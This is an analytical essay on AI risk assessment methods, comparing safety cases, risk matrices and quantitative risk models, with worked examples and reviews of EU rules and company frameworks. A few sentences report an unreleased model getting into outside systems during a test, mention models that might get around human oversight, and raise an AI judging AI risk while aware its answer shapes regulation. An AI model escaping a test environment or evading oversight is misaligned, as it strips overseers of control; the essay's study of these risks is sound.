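A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For advanced AI, the main arguments are that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had that ability, and that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

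If a developer claims that its model can't help a novice make a pathogen, the smaller claims might be that testers brought out the model's full ability, that the tests resemble real laboratory work, and that nobody could restore the missing knowledge with further training. The developer should also list what would prove each claim wrong, such as a user getting a much better answer by rewording the question.

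Calling a system "safe enough" means judging that its remaining risk is acceptable, which is hard to do without some idea of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A safety case doesn't require a probability, but it can still rely on the two-factor definition of risk, either implicitly, as a capability threshold does, or by using a risk model as part of its evidence.

Researchers who tried to attach probabilities to safety cases found that small doubts about individual claims add up. If an argument depends on 20 independent claims and the developer is 99% sure of each, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. To be 99% sure of the whole argument, the developer would have to be about 99.95% sure of every claim. One false claim needn't cause a disaster, since another safeguard may still work, but the argument would no longer prove its conclusion.

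Touzet and colleagues object that a safety case isn't a substitute for a risk model, because the people who write one look for enough evidence to support a claim instead of mapping all the ways a system could fail. They may also replace a claim they can't test with a similar but different one that they can. For example, "no novice could make a pathogen with this model's help" might become "the model fails this biology exam". The safety engineer Nancy Leveson similarly worries that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't, so she suggests that they try to show it's unsafe.

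Touzet and colleagues report that by 2025 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to include safety cases in their frameworks. Anthropic mentioned using them to argue that it had reduced risks to an acceptable level, and Google DeepMind proposed using them to help decide how robust its models should be. Leveson's objection is especially relevant when a developer writes its own safety case, because the people who write it work for the company that wants to release the model. The argument would be much more convincing if an outside team had the access and time to challenge it.

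### What the EU requires and what developers do

The EU places some limits on developers' choice of method. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers companies whose models pose "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most advanced models. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the Code or by other suitable means. The Code, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, commits signatories to adopting a state-of-the-art framework for keeping these risks acceptable.

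Signatories to the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must carry out both risk modelling and risk estimation. They must ultimately estimate the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A signatory that only tests its models' abilities therefore hasn't met all its commitments. The Code still lets developers present their estimates in a risk matrix.

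The requirement is less strict than it sounds. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the Code states that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", except where a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. But Jackson and colleagues note that the Code doesn't define the state of the art in risk modelling and that experts don't agree on what it is, so a regulator that wants to challenge a weak risk model will have to argue about what a good one looks like. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start to enforce them.

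The late-2025 review suggests that developers had much to improve. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria they adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. On risk modelling, Meta scored 41%, xAI 31%, and the other ten companies between 4% and 29%.

Meta did best because it maps the paths that could lead to each catastrophe and gives an example scenario for each. xAI describes five steps by which someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. The reviewers considered this the only actual risk model in any of the frameworks. No company published probabilities or severities for its scenarios.

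Some of the frameworks contain parts of a matrix anyway. Cohere rates the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high. NVIDIA defines risk as likelihood times severity times observability, which closely resembles the risk priority number. Stelling and colleagues call NVIDIA's scheme sophisticated, but if the three factors are ordinal scores, multiplying them has the same faults as it does in the risk priority number.

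These scores measure what companies had promised in one kind of document. They don't show what the companies did in private or whether their methods worked. The reviewers work for SaferAI, which develops risk models and helped to write one of the frameworks. It also chose criteria that reward risk modelling. But the reviewers published their reasons for every score, so readers can check them, and a different weighting wouldn't change the fact that the companies never published probabilities.

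The review is also out of date for at least some companies. Anthropic released a new version of its policy in February 2026, too late for the reviewers to include. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet the EU's Code and California's law on frontier AI, but the company kept its capability thresholds as the foundation. The framework covers models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally that might get around human oversight.

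In August, OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that these changes followed an incident in which an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test. Outsiders can't tell whether the new rules keep the risk acceptable unless OpenAI publishes an estimate of the remaining risk and the most risk it will accept.

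### Inputs that nobody can validate

Nobody can check a model of an AI catastrophe against past AI catastrophes, and Jackson and colleagues point out that such models are meant to help avoid the events that would test them. This is the most serious weakness of risk models and Bayesian networks, and the matrix shares it. A risk model may be more misleading than the matrix in one respect, because a figure like "£81 million" looks more like a measurement than an orange cell does.

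Analysts can test some parts of the estimate. In the hospital example, researchers could check the second row of the table by giving one group of novice hackers access to the AI model and another group none, then comparing how often each gets into a practice network. The chance of spreading unnoticed, which matters most, would be harder to test because it depends on how real hospitals respond.

It also helps to build several models with different assumptions. Suppose one team puts the hospitals' expected loss at £40 million and another puts it at £160 million, but both find that better monitoring would prevent more damage than better backups. The hospitals can then buy the monitoring without knowing which total is right. Jackson and colleagues think such agreement may matter more for decisions than the accuracy of the totals. But they admit that nobody has settled how to combine models that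 disagree, and models that share a mistake can agree on a wrong answer.

Some teams now use AI models to simulate the experts who supply the estimates, because qualified people are scarce and expensive. Early results look promising in that the simulated estimates often correlate with those of human experts, though this doesn't show that either set is right. Asking an AI model how dangerous AI models are is also somewhat circular, particularly if it can detect that its answer will affect how people regulate them.

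The case for replacing the matrix with one of these methods has not been tested directly. Jackson and colleagues compare scenario-based models with Bayesian networks only by their assumptions and strengths, and their review of the field mentions no study that tried either method and a matrix on the same AI risks. Wisakanto and colleagues asked experts to review their method but did not test it against a plain matrix.

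It would be easiest to start comparing the methods on common harms. Researchers could ask one team to rate 20 types of AI-assisted fraud on a matrix and another to build simple risk models of them, then compare both rankings with the actual losses a year later. This would show whether the extra work of modelling improves the ranking when there are enough data to check, though it wouldn't settle which method is better for catastrophes.

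## Arguments for and against starting AI risk analysis from the two axes

AI developers can't build a detailed risk model for every harm their systems might cause. If a company has listed 200 possible harms and has enough staff to model ten of them this year, an obvious way to start choosing the ten is to give each harm a quick rating for probability and severity.

Someone who recommends the matrix as a benchmark for AI risk could be making any of three claims:

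- It is a sensible first step before more detailed analysis.
- It is the standard against which people should compare other methods.
- It can settle decisions, such as whether to release a model.

A first step used for screening only has to pass the serious risks on to the next stage. A standard for comparison doesn't even have to be good. Doctors often test a new drug against the usual treatment, even if that treatment is mediocre, because patients would otherwise get it. A method used to settle a decision has to meet much higher demands.

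Researchers already use the two factors as a first step and as a standard, often without a grid. *Which AI safety benchmark do we need most in 2025*, a post on the forum LessWrong, sets research priorities from a table of hazards that the organisation CeSIA compiled. For each hazard, the table gives a median case, a rough probability and an estimate of the damage. The post multiplies probability by damage, and then by how far existing tests are from detecting the hazard perfectly. This method is quick, but a median case can leave out most of the risk. In the port example, the median cyberattack costs £100,000 and the average one about £39 million.

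Yu and colleagues used probability and severity as a standard for judging AI safety tests, and Stelling and colleagues did the same when scoring companies' safety frameworks.

### Four premises

The strongest case for the matrix as a first step and as a standard has four premises:

1. Probability and severity give people from different fields a common language.
2. Rating risks by these two factors is cheap and quick.
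3. Researchers know the faults of the matrix, and designers can repair some of them.
4. The two axes let people compare risks from AI with other risks.

If all four claims are true, a company loses little by starting with probability and severity, and anyone who proposes a slower method should show that it works better. The number of organisations that already use matrices is weak evidence of how well they work, so the argument doesn't rely on it.

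The first premise is true of safety engineering. Touzet and colleagues describe Guide 51 as the root of many international standards on product risks, so engineers from different industries often start from the same definition. But Touzet and colleagues note that economists sometimes use "risk" to mean variability, and that in finance it can mean uncertainty about returns. A former banker at an AI company might call a project risky partly because it could do much better than expected.

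Even people who use the same two words can measure different things. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, explain how the chipmaker NVIDIA scores a hazard from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Duration and speed of onset together make up severity, so the number of people harmed isn't in the formula. A fault that instantly and permanently deletes one customer's photos gets the highest possible severity, 4. A temporary outage that builds up gradually and affects millions of people gets the lowest, 1. (The document's sample entry gives disinformation a risk of 49, which no combination of the listed scores can produce. The nearest is 48.)

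Defenders can reply that NVIDIA should define severity better, and that numbers make it possible to translate between organisations' labels, since a 3% chance is the same whether an organisation calls it "rare" or "probable". This is a good reply, but it supports the definition and the continuous plot more than it supports the grid, because each organisation chooses its own categories.

The second premise, that ratings take little time and money, is hard to deny. If each rating takes 15 minutes, the company can rate its 200 harms in 50 hours. If a risk model takes two weeks, modelling them all would take one person nearly eight years. However, Jackson and colleagues warn that estimates without a structured set of scenarios can't produce a coherent picture of the risk. Ratings are quick partly because raters skip the work of defining those scenarios, so one rater might give "AI-assisted cyberattack"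 a low severity while thinking of a stolen password, and another might give it a high severity while thinking of a national power cut.

The company could fix much of this by writing a short scenario for each harm first. Even at half an hour per harm, that adds only 100 hours. But other first steps are quick too. Before it scores any hazards, NVIDIA gives each AI model a preliminary rating from 1 to 5 for its intended use, its capabilities and how independently it acts, and takes the highest of the three. Staff can check whether a model acts without a user's approval, whereas they would have to guess the probability of a disaster. NVIDIA's method shows that speed alone is no reason to choose the matrix. It isn't proof that the method works better than a matrix, because Simkin and colleagues admit that such a simple method has problems with reliability.

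### Known faults and comparisons with other risks

Researchers have proved that a risk matrix can rank risks in the wrong order, and they have found that tenfold categories make such errors smaller and rarer. But people who write about AI risk often repeat the matrix's faults.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) is a catalogue for people who write AI safety standards. The instructions in its entry on matrices are to multiply a likelihood score by a severity score, usually from 1 to 5, and the entry lists no drawbacks. In its sample scale, the lowest likelihood level covers everything below 1%, and the highest severity level starts at one death or $10 million of damage. An accident that kills one person therefore gets the same severity score as human extinction. Gipiškis and colleagues chose to describe each method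 without advising when to use it. That explains why the entry has no warnings, but it doesn't explain why they included the instruction to multiply the scores.

They also put the catalogue in the public domain so that standards committees can copy its text directly. Copying could spread the catalogue's faults, but it would spread corrections just as easily. Wisakanto and colleagues' grid for AI shows that careful design can avoid many of the old problems. But no choice of categories will reveal that two risks have a common cause, or provide evidence for a guessed probability.

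In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argue for a version of the fourth premise, that the two axes let people compare AI with other risks. They argue that numerical estimates would let people compare AI with better-studied risks. The American aviation regulator, for example, requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. If AI developers published a similar limit, the public could ask why it was higher or lower than the one for aircraft.

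Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can hide uncertainty and look more precise than they are, particularly when people use them to compare domains or allocate resources.

A company must also say whose losses it is comparing. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) points out that if a terrorist used an AI system to build a biological weapon, society would bear the harm, not the developer. A severity scale based on the developer's own losses could rate losing a lawsuit as more severe than an epidemic.

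The company can address both problems by publishing a range for each estimate and a separate scale for harm to other people. Comparisons would then be rougher but still useful. The aviation rule has no grid either. It specifies one kind of failure and the highest frequency the regulator will accept.

### What a fair comparison would need

The four premises also support using the matrix as a standard for other methods, but the researchers would have to specify which matrix. Anyone promoting a new risk model could easily make it look good by comparing it with a three-by-three grid of multiplied scores. A tenfold grid with numerical limits would be a fairer comparison, as would a list that sorts risks by rough expected loss.

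Researchers would also have to judge each method by the decisions it leads to. Jackson and colleagues note that developers don't design safety cases to estimate likelihood and impact. If researchers scored each method on whether it produced those two estimates, a safety case would score lower even if writing it had led the developer to find and fix a dangerous flaw. If a two-week risk model leads to no better choice of safeguards than a 15-minute rating, the company shouldn't pay for the model.

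### Koessler and Schuett's recommendation

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) makes the best-known recommendation of risk matrices to AI companies. It reviews ten techniques from industries such as finance, aviation and nuclear power, for use by companies that want to build AI as capable as people at a wide range of tasks. It strongly recommends only three: lists that classify risks, the Delphi method of surveying experts, and risk matrices.

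They argue for including the matrix because it is easy to use, presents risks clearly to managers and auditors, and lets a company rank AI catastrophes alongside its other risks. They cite IEC 31010 for most of these benefits, but they don't cite a test of whether matrices improve decisions.

Koessler and Schuett also list three limitations. People can reasonably disagree about which harms are equally severe and how much weight severity should get. Ratings depend on how finely someone divides the risks. And because the priority levels are ordinal, two risks at the lowest level aren't necessarily as important together as one at the next level up. They don't mention that a matrix can rank the smaller of two risks above the larger, which is surprising because they recommend the tool for setting priorities.

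Their recommendation also supports using the matrix as a first step less than it seems to. They divide risk assessment into identifying risks, analysing them and evaluating whether they need treatment, and they put the matrix in the last stage. By then a company should already have listed its risks and estimated their likelihood with other techniques. This is closer to using the matrix to settle decisions than to starting with it, although they tell companies to combine several techniques and warn that all ten techniques together aren't enough for catastrophic AI risks.

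They give one example of a decision rule, that a company must always treat risks with both the highest severity and the highest likelihood. A matrix is fairly safe for this rule, because if a rating is too high, the company only wastes some money on safeguards. A rule that lets a company ignore any risk in a green cell would be much more dangerous.

For AI, Koessler and Schuett suggest adding a "global" severity level above "catastrophic" and giving severity more weight than likelihood. A global disaster with a medium likelihood would then rank above a major one with the highest likelihood. This would correct some of the matrix's worst rankings. But Koessler and Schuett accept that estimates of the likelihood of such disasters may be highly speculative.

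### What splitting a risk does to its rating

Koessler and Schuett write that describing risks in more detail produces a longer list of them, each with a lower likelihood and a lower severity. This is important for AI because nobody has agreed on a standard list of harms.

Suppose there is a 6% chance over five years that an AI-assisted attack shuts down a vital public service. That falls in the 5–25% category of Britain's National Risk Register. If an official divides the risk into ten entries, one each for water, electricity, hospitals and so on, each might have a 0.6% chance. All ten would then fall in the 0.2–1% category, two rows lower, although the country is in as much danger as before.

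Splitting a risk into several entries may lower only one of its ratings. Dividing the attack by target lowers the likelihood of each entry, but a shutdown of the electricity supply may be as severe as anything in the original entry. Dividing a single accident by victim lowers only the severity. If a faulty AI system would cost ten regions £1 million each at the same time, each regional entry would have the original likelihood and a tenth of the original severity.

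Dividing a risk into *steps* can raise the likelihood rating. Koessler and Schuett suggest that a company could replace "terrorist attack with a novel pathogen" with the risks of users getting past each safeguard. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting past the model's filters, then a 10% chance of understanding the instructions and a 20% chance of making the pathogen work. The chance of an attack is 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.6%. A team that rates only the first step would enter 30%, which is fifty times as high. If the team also gives that step the severity of the whole attack, it will greatly overrate the risk.

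Koessler and Schuett advise companies to keep the level of detail as consistent as possible. This is sensible but hard to do, because nobody can say whether "AI-assisted fraud" and "loss of control" are equally detailed. It would help to rate the whole risk as well as its parts, so that a manager who sees ten green entries also sees the orange one they were split from. An auditor should check for such splitting especially when a low rating would let a product team avoid extra scrutiny.

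### Agreement and disagreement since 2023

Later publications have mostly continued to list the matrix without adding much evidence for it. Gipiškis and colleagues' catalogue includes eight of Koessler and Schuett's ten techniques, in the same order, so its inclusion of the matrix probably isn't an independent endorsement. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) refers readers to Koessler and Schuett's review and predicts that severity scales and probabilistic risk assessment will become widely used for AI. It misleadingly describes probabilistic risk assessment as a kind of risk matrix, though only some versions, such as Wisakanto and colleagues', end with a grid.

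In its entry on risk matrices, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives examples only from fields other than AI, such as credit risk and supply chains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that some AI developers include basic matrices in their safety frameworks, and cites NVIDIA. This is evidence of slightly wider use, though NVIDIA's scoring formula has three factors instead of two. The 2026 edition also cautions that not every method it lists will suit every developer.

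*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) criticises AI companies' policies for lacking quantitative or even semi-quantitative risk assessment. A matrix with numerical categories is semi-quantitative, so by that standard it would improve on many of those policies.

An analysis that starts with another method can also end with the matrix, because a method that finds many problems still needs some way to rank them. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding actions that would make a system unsafe, such as a pilot braking too late. *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) applies it to electric aircraft that take off vertically. The paper lists poor resolution, inaccurate numbers and biased judgement among the weaknesses of matrices, but uses an adapted matrix to decide which unsafe actions to deal with first.

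Murray and colleagues object to relying on verbal ratings. Almost any result will fit an analyst's prediction that AI will increase cybercrime "significantly", whereas if the analyst predicts a tenfold increase and losses hardly change, the model clearly needs correcting. But Murray and colleagues still define risk by the frequency and size of harm, and they don't claim that their method works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption.

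Most of this disagreement is about the grid and the quality of the estimates. Proposals to replace probability and severity altogether are rarer. Chin starts from seven other dimensions and the path from hazard to harm, but a company choosing ten harms out of 200 would still have to ask which are likely and which are severe.

### The case against an early rating

Some objections apply even if the company treats its ratings as a rough first sort. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one hears. In an experiment published in 1974, Kahneman and Tversky spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25 among people who saw a 10 and 45 among those who saw a 65.

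An early risk rating is more informative than a random number from a wheel, so analysts should give it some weight, but they may give it too much. Suppose a team first puts the chance of a harm at 0.5%, and later tests point to 6%. If the team moves only halfway on a logarithmic scale, it will settle on about 1.7%, which is one row too low on the National Risk Register's scale. It is uncertain how often this happens to teams that analyse AI, but a company can reduce the risk with little effort by hiding the first rating from the people who do the detailed analysis.

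Hiding the preliminary rating won't help if nobody does a detailed analysis. Stelling and colleagues criticise OpenAI for completing its risk modelling only after it has decided which risks to track. At NVIDIA, a model with one of the two lowest preliminary ratings needs only a record of its test results, while one with the highest needs a detailed assessment and approval from an independent committee. NVIDIA repeats its assessments when a product changes significantly or a serious hazard occurs, but an early underestimate could go uncorrected until then.

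Analysts can't assign probabilities to disasters they haven't imagined, which *Dark Speculation* (2025) identifies as the central limitation of current AI risk analysis. It proposes that one group write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters then estimate the probability and cost of each catastrophe. It recommends keeping the two groups independent, partly so that writers don't drop a story because an underwriter finds it far-fetched. If this is right, rating can't be the first step. Defenders of the two axes can accept that, since Kaplan and Garrick also start by asking what can go wrong.

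Another objection is that readers may treat a cell's colour as a finding. Ziosi and colleagues worry about "premature closure around simplified risk scores". The EU's code of practice accepts, among other formats, a matrix entry such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", and a busy official may read nothing else. The purpose of an assessment can make this worse. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, a risk assessment aims to "build an argument internally and externally that your system will be safe". A team with that aim has little reason to check the analysis behind a green cell.

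The same paper raises a problem with the severity axis. The severity of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, seems infinite. Multiplying by infinity would make a 1 in a trillion chance of catastrophe as bad as a 1 in 10 chance, and the company could never release anything. But the number of people alive is finite. With eight billion people, the expected deaths are 0.008 in the first case and 800 million in the second. People who also count future generations will get much larger numbers, but they can still tell the two cases apart by their probabilities.

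The most serious objection to an early rating is that it may remove rare catastrophes from further analysis. On Gipiškis and colleagues' sample scale, a catastrophe with a probability below 1% scores 1 × 5 = 5 out of 25, however many people it would kill. A company that models only harms scoring 8 or more will never examine such a catastrophe. NVIDIA's formula has a similar weakness. If the worst possible hazard has a very low probability, it scores 16 out of 64, the same as a frequent hazard with middling scores on the other factors.

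The company could instead analyse everything in the top severity category, regardless of likelihood. But in the Delphi survey of AI experts, all 24 risks had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, so this rule would exclude none. A workable compromise is to drop a possible catastrophe only when there is strong evidence, not just a rater's low guess, that it's very unlikely. The company could also use one or two of its ten risk models each year on randomly chosen low-rated harms. If these turn out to be serious, it will know that its first sort isn't working.

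### Three risks rated two ways

Suppose an AI company compares three risks for the coming year. Its customer service chatbot is certain to make small refund mistakes. An AI system that helps run an electricity grid could cause a national blackout, a very unlikely event that engineers understand well. AI agents could disrupt a payment network in a way that nobody has studied much.

The company tries two grids. One multiplies the scores and uses Gipiškis and colleagues' sample scale, whose second likelihood level runs from 1% to 10%. The other adds the scores and uses categories that each span a factor of ten. Its likelihood levels run from 1 (0.01–0.1%) to 4 (10–100%), and its loss levels run from 1 ($100,000 to $1 million) to 6 ($10–100 billion). For the payment network, the raters enter the logarithmic midpoint of each range, which gives a 2% chance of losing $500 million.

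| Risk | Chance | Loss if it happens | Multiplied score | Tenfold score | Expected loss, middle | Expected loss, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund mistakes | 100% | $300,000–500,000 | 5 × 1 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 | $400,000 | $300,000–500,000 |
| Blackout | 0.2–0.4% | $15–25 billion | 1 × 5 = 5 | 2 + 6 = 8 | $60 million | $30–100 million |
| Payment network | 0.2–20% | $50 million–5 billion | 2 × 5 = 10 | 3 + 4 = 7 | $10 million | $100,000–1 billion |

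The refund mistakes and the blackout get the same multiplied score, although the blackout's expected loss is 150 times as large. The multiplied scores also put the payment network first, but for a bad reason. On that scale, a 2% chance of losing $11 million, an expected loss of only $220,000, would also score 10 and rank above the blackout.

The tenfold grid does much better. It ranks the blackout first, the payment network second and the refund mistakes last, as the middle estimates do. The blackout clearly belongs above the refund mistakes, because even its lowest estimate is 60 times their highest.

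It may still be wrong about the payment network, because the expected loss there could be smaller than that of the refund mistakes or ten times the highest estimate for the blackout. Suppose the company considers chances of 0.2%, 2% and 20% equally plausible, and likewise losses of $50 million, $500 million and $5 billion. The average chance is 7.4% and the average loss is $1.85 billion. If the chance and the loss are unrelated, the expected loss is about $137 million, more than twice that of the blackout. The raters entered the middle of each range, which gives an expected loss of only $10 million, and the grid does not show that they did so.

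This difference could change whether the company buys a $30 million safeguard that would reliably protect the payment network. The safeguard would seem too expensive if the expected loss were $10 million, but well worth buying if it were $137 million.

Expected loss doesn't determine which risk to address first either. If a $50,000 software update would prevent all the refund mistakes, the company should probably install it straight away, even though those mistakes are the smallest of the three risks.

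The ranges need four numbers for each harm, a low and a high estimate of both chance and loss, whereas a matrix needs two ratings. A small team could write down the 800 numbers for 200 harms in a few weeks. The company could then choose its ten risk models mainly from the harms with the highest upper estimates, which would include the blackout and the payment network but not the refund mistakes.
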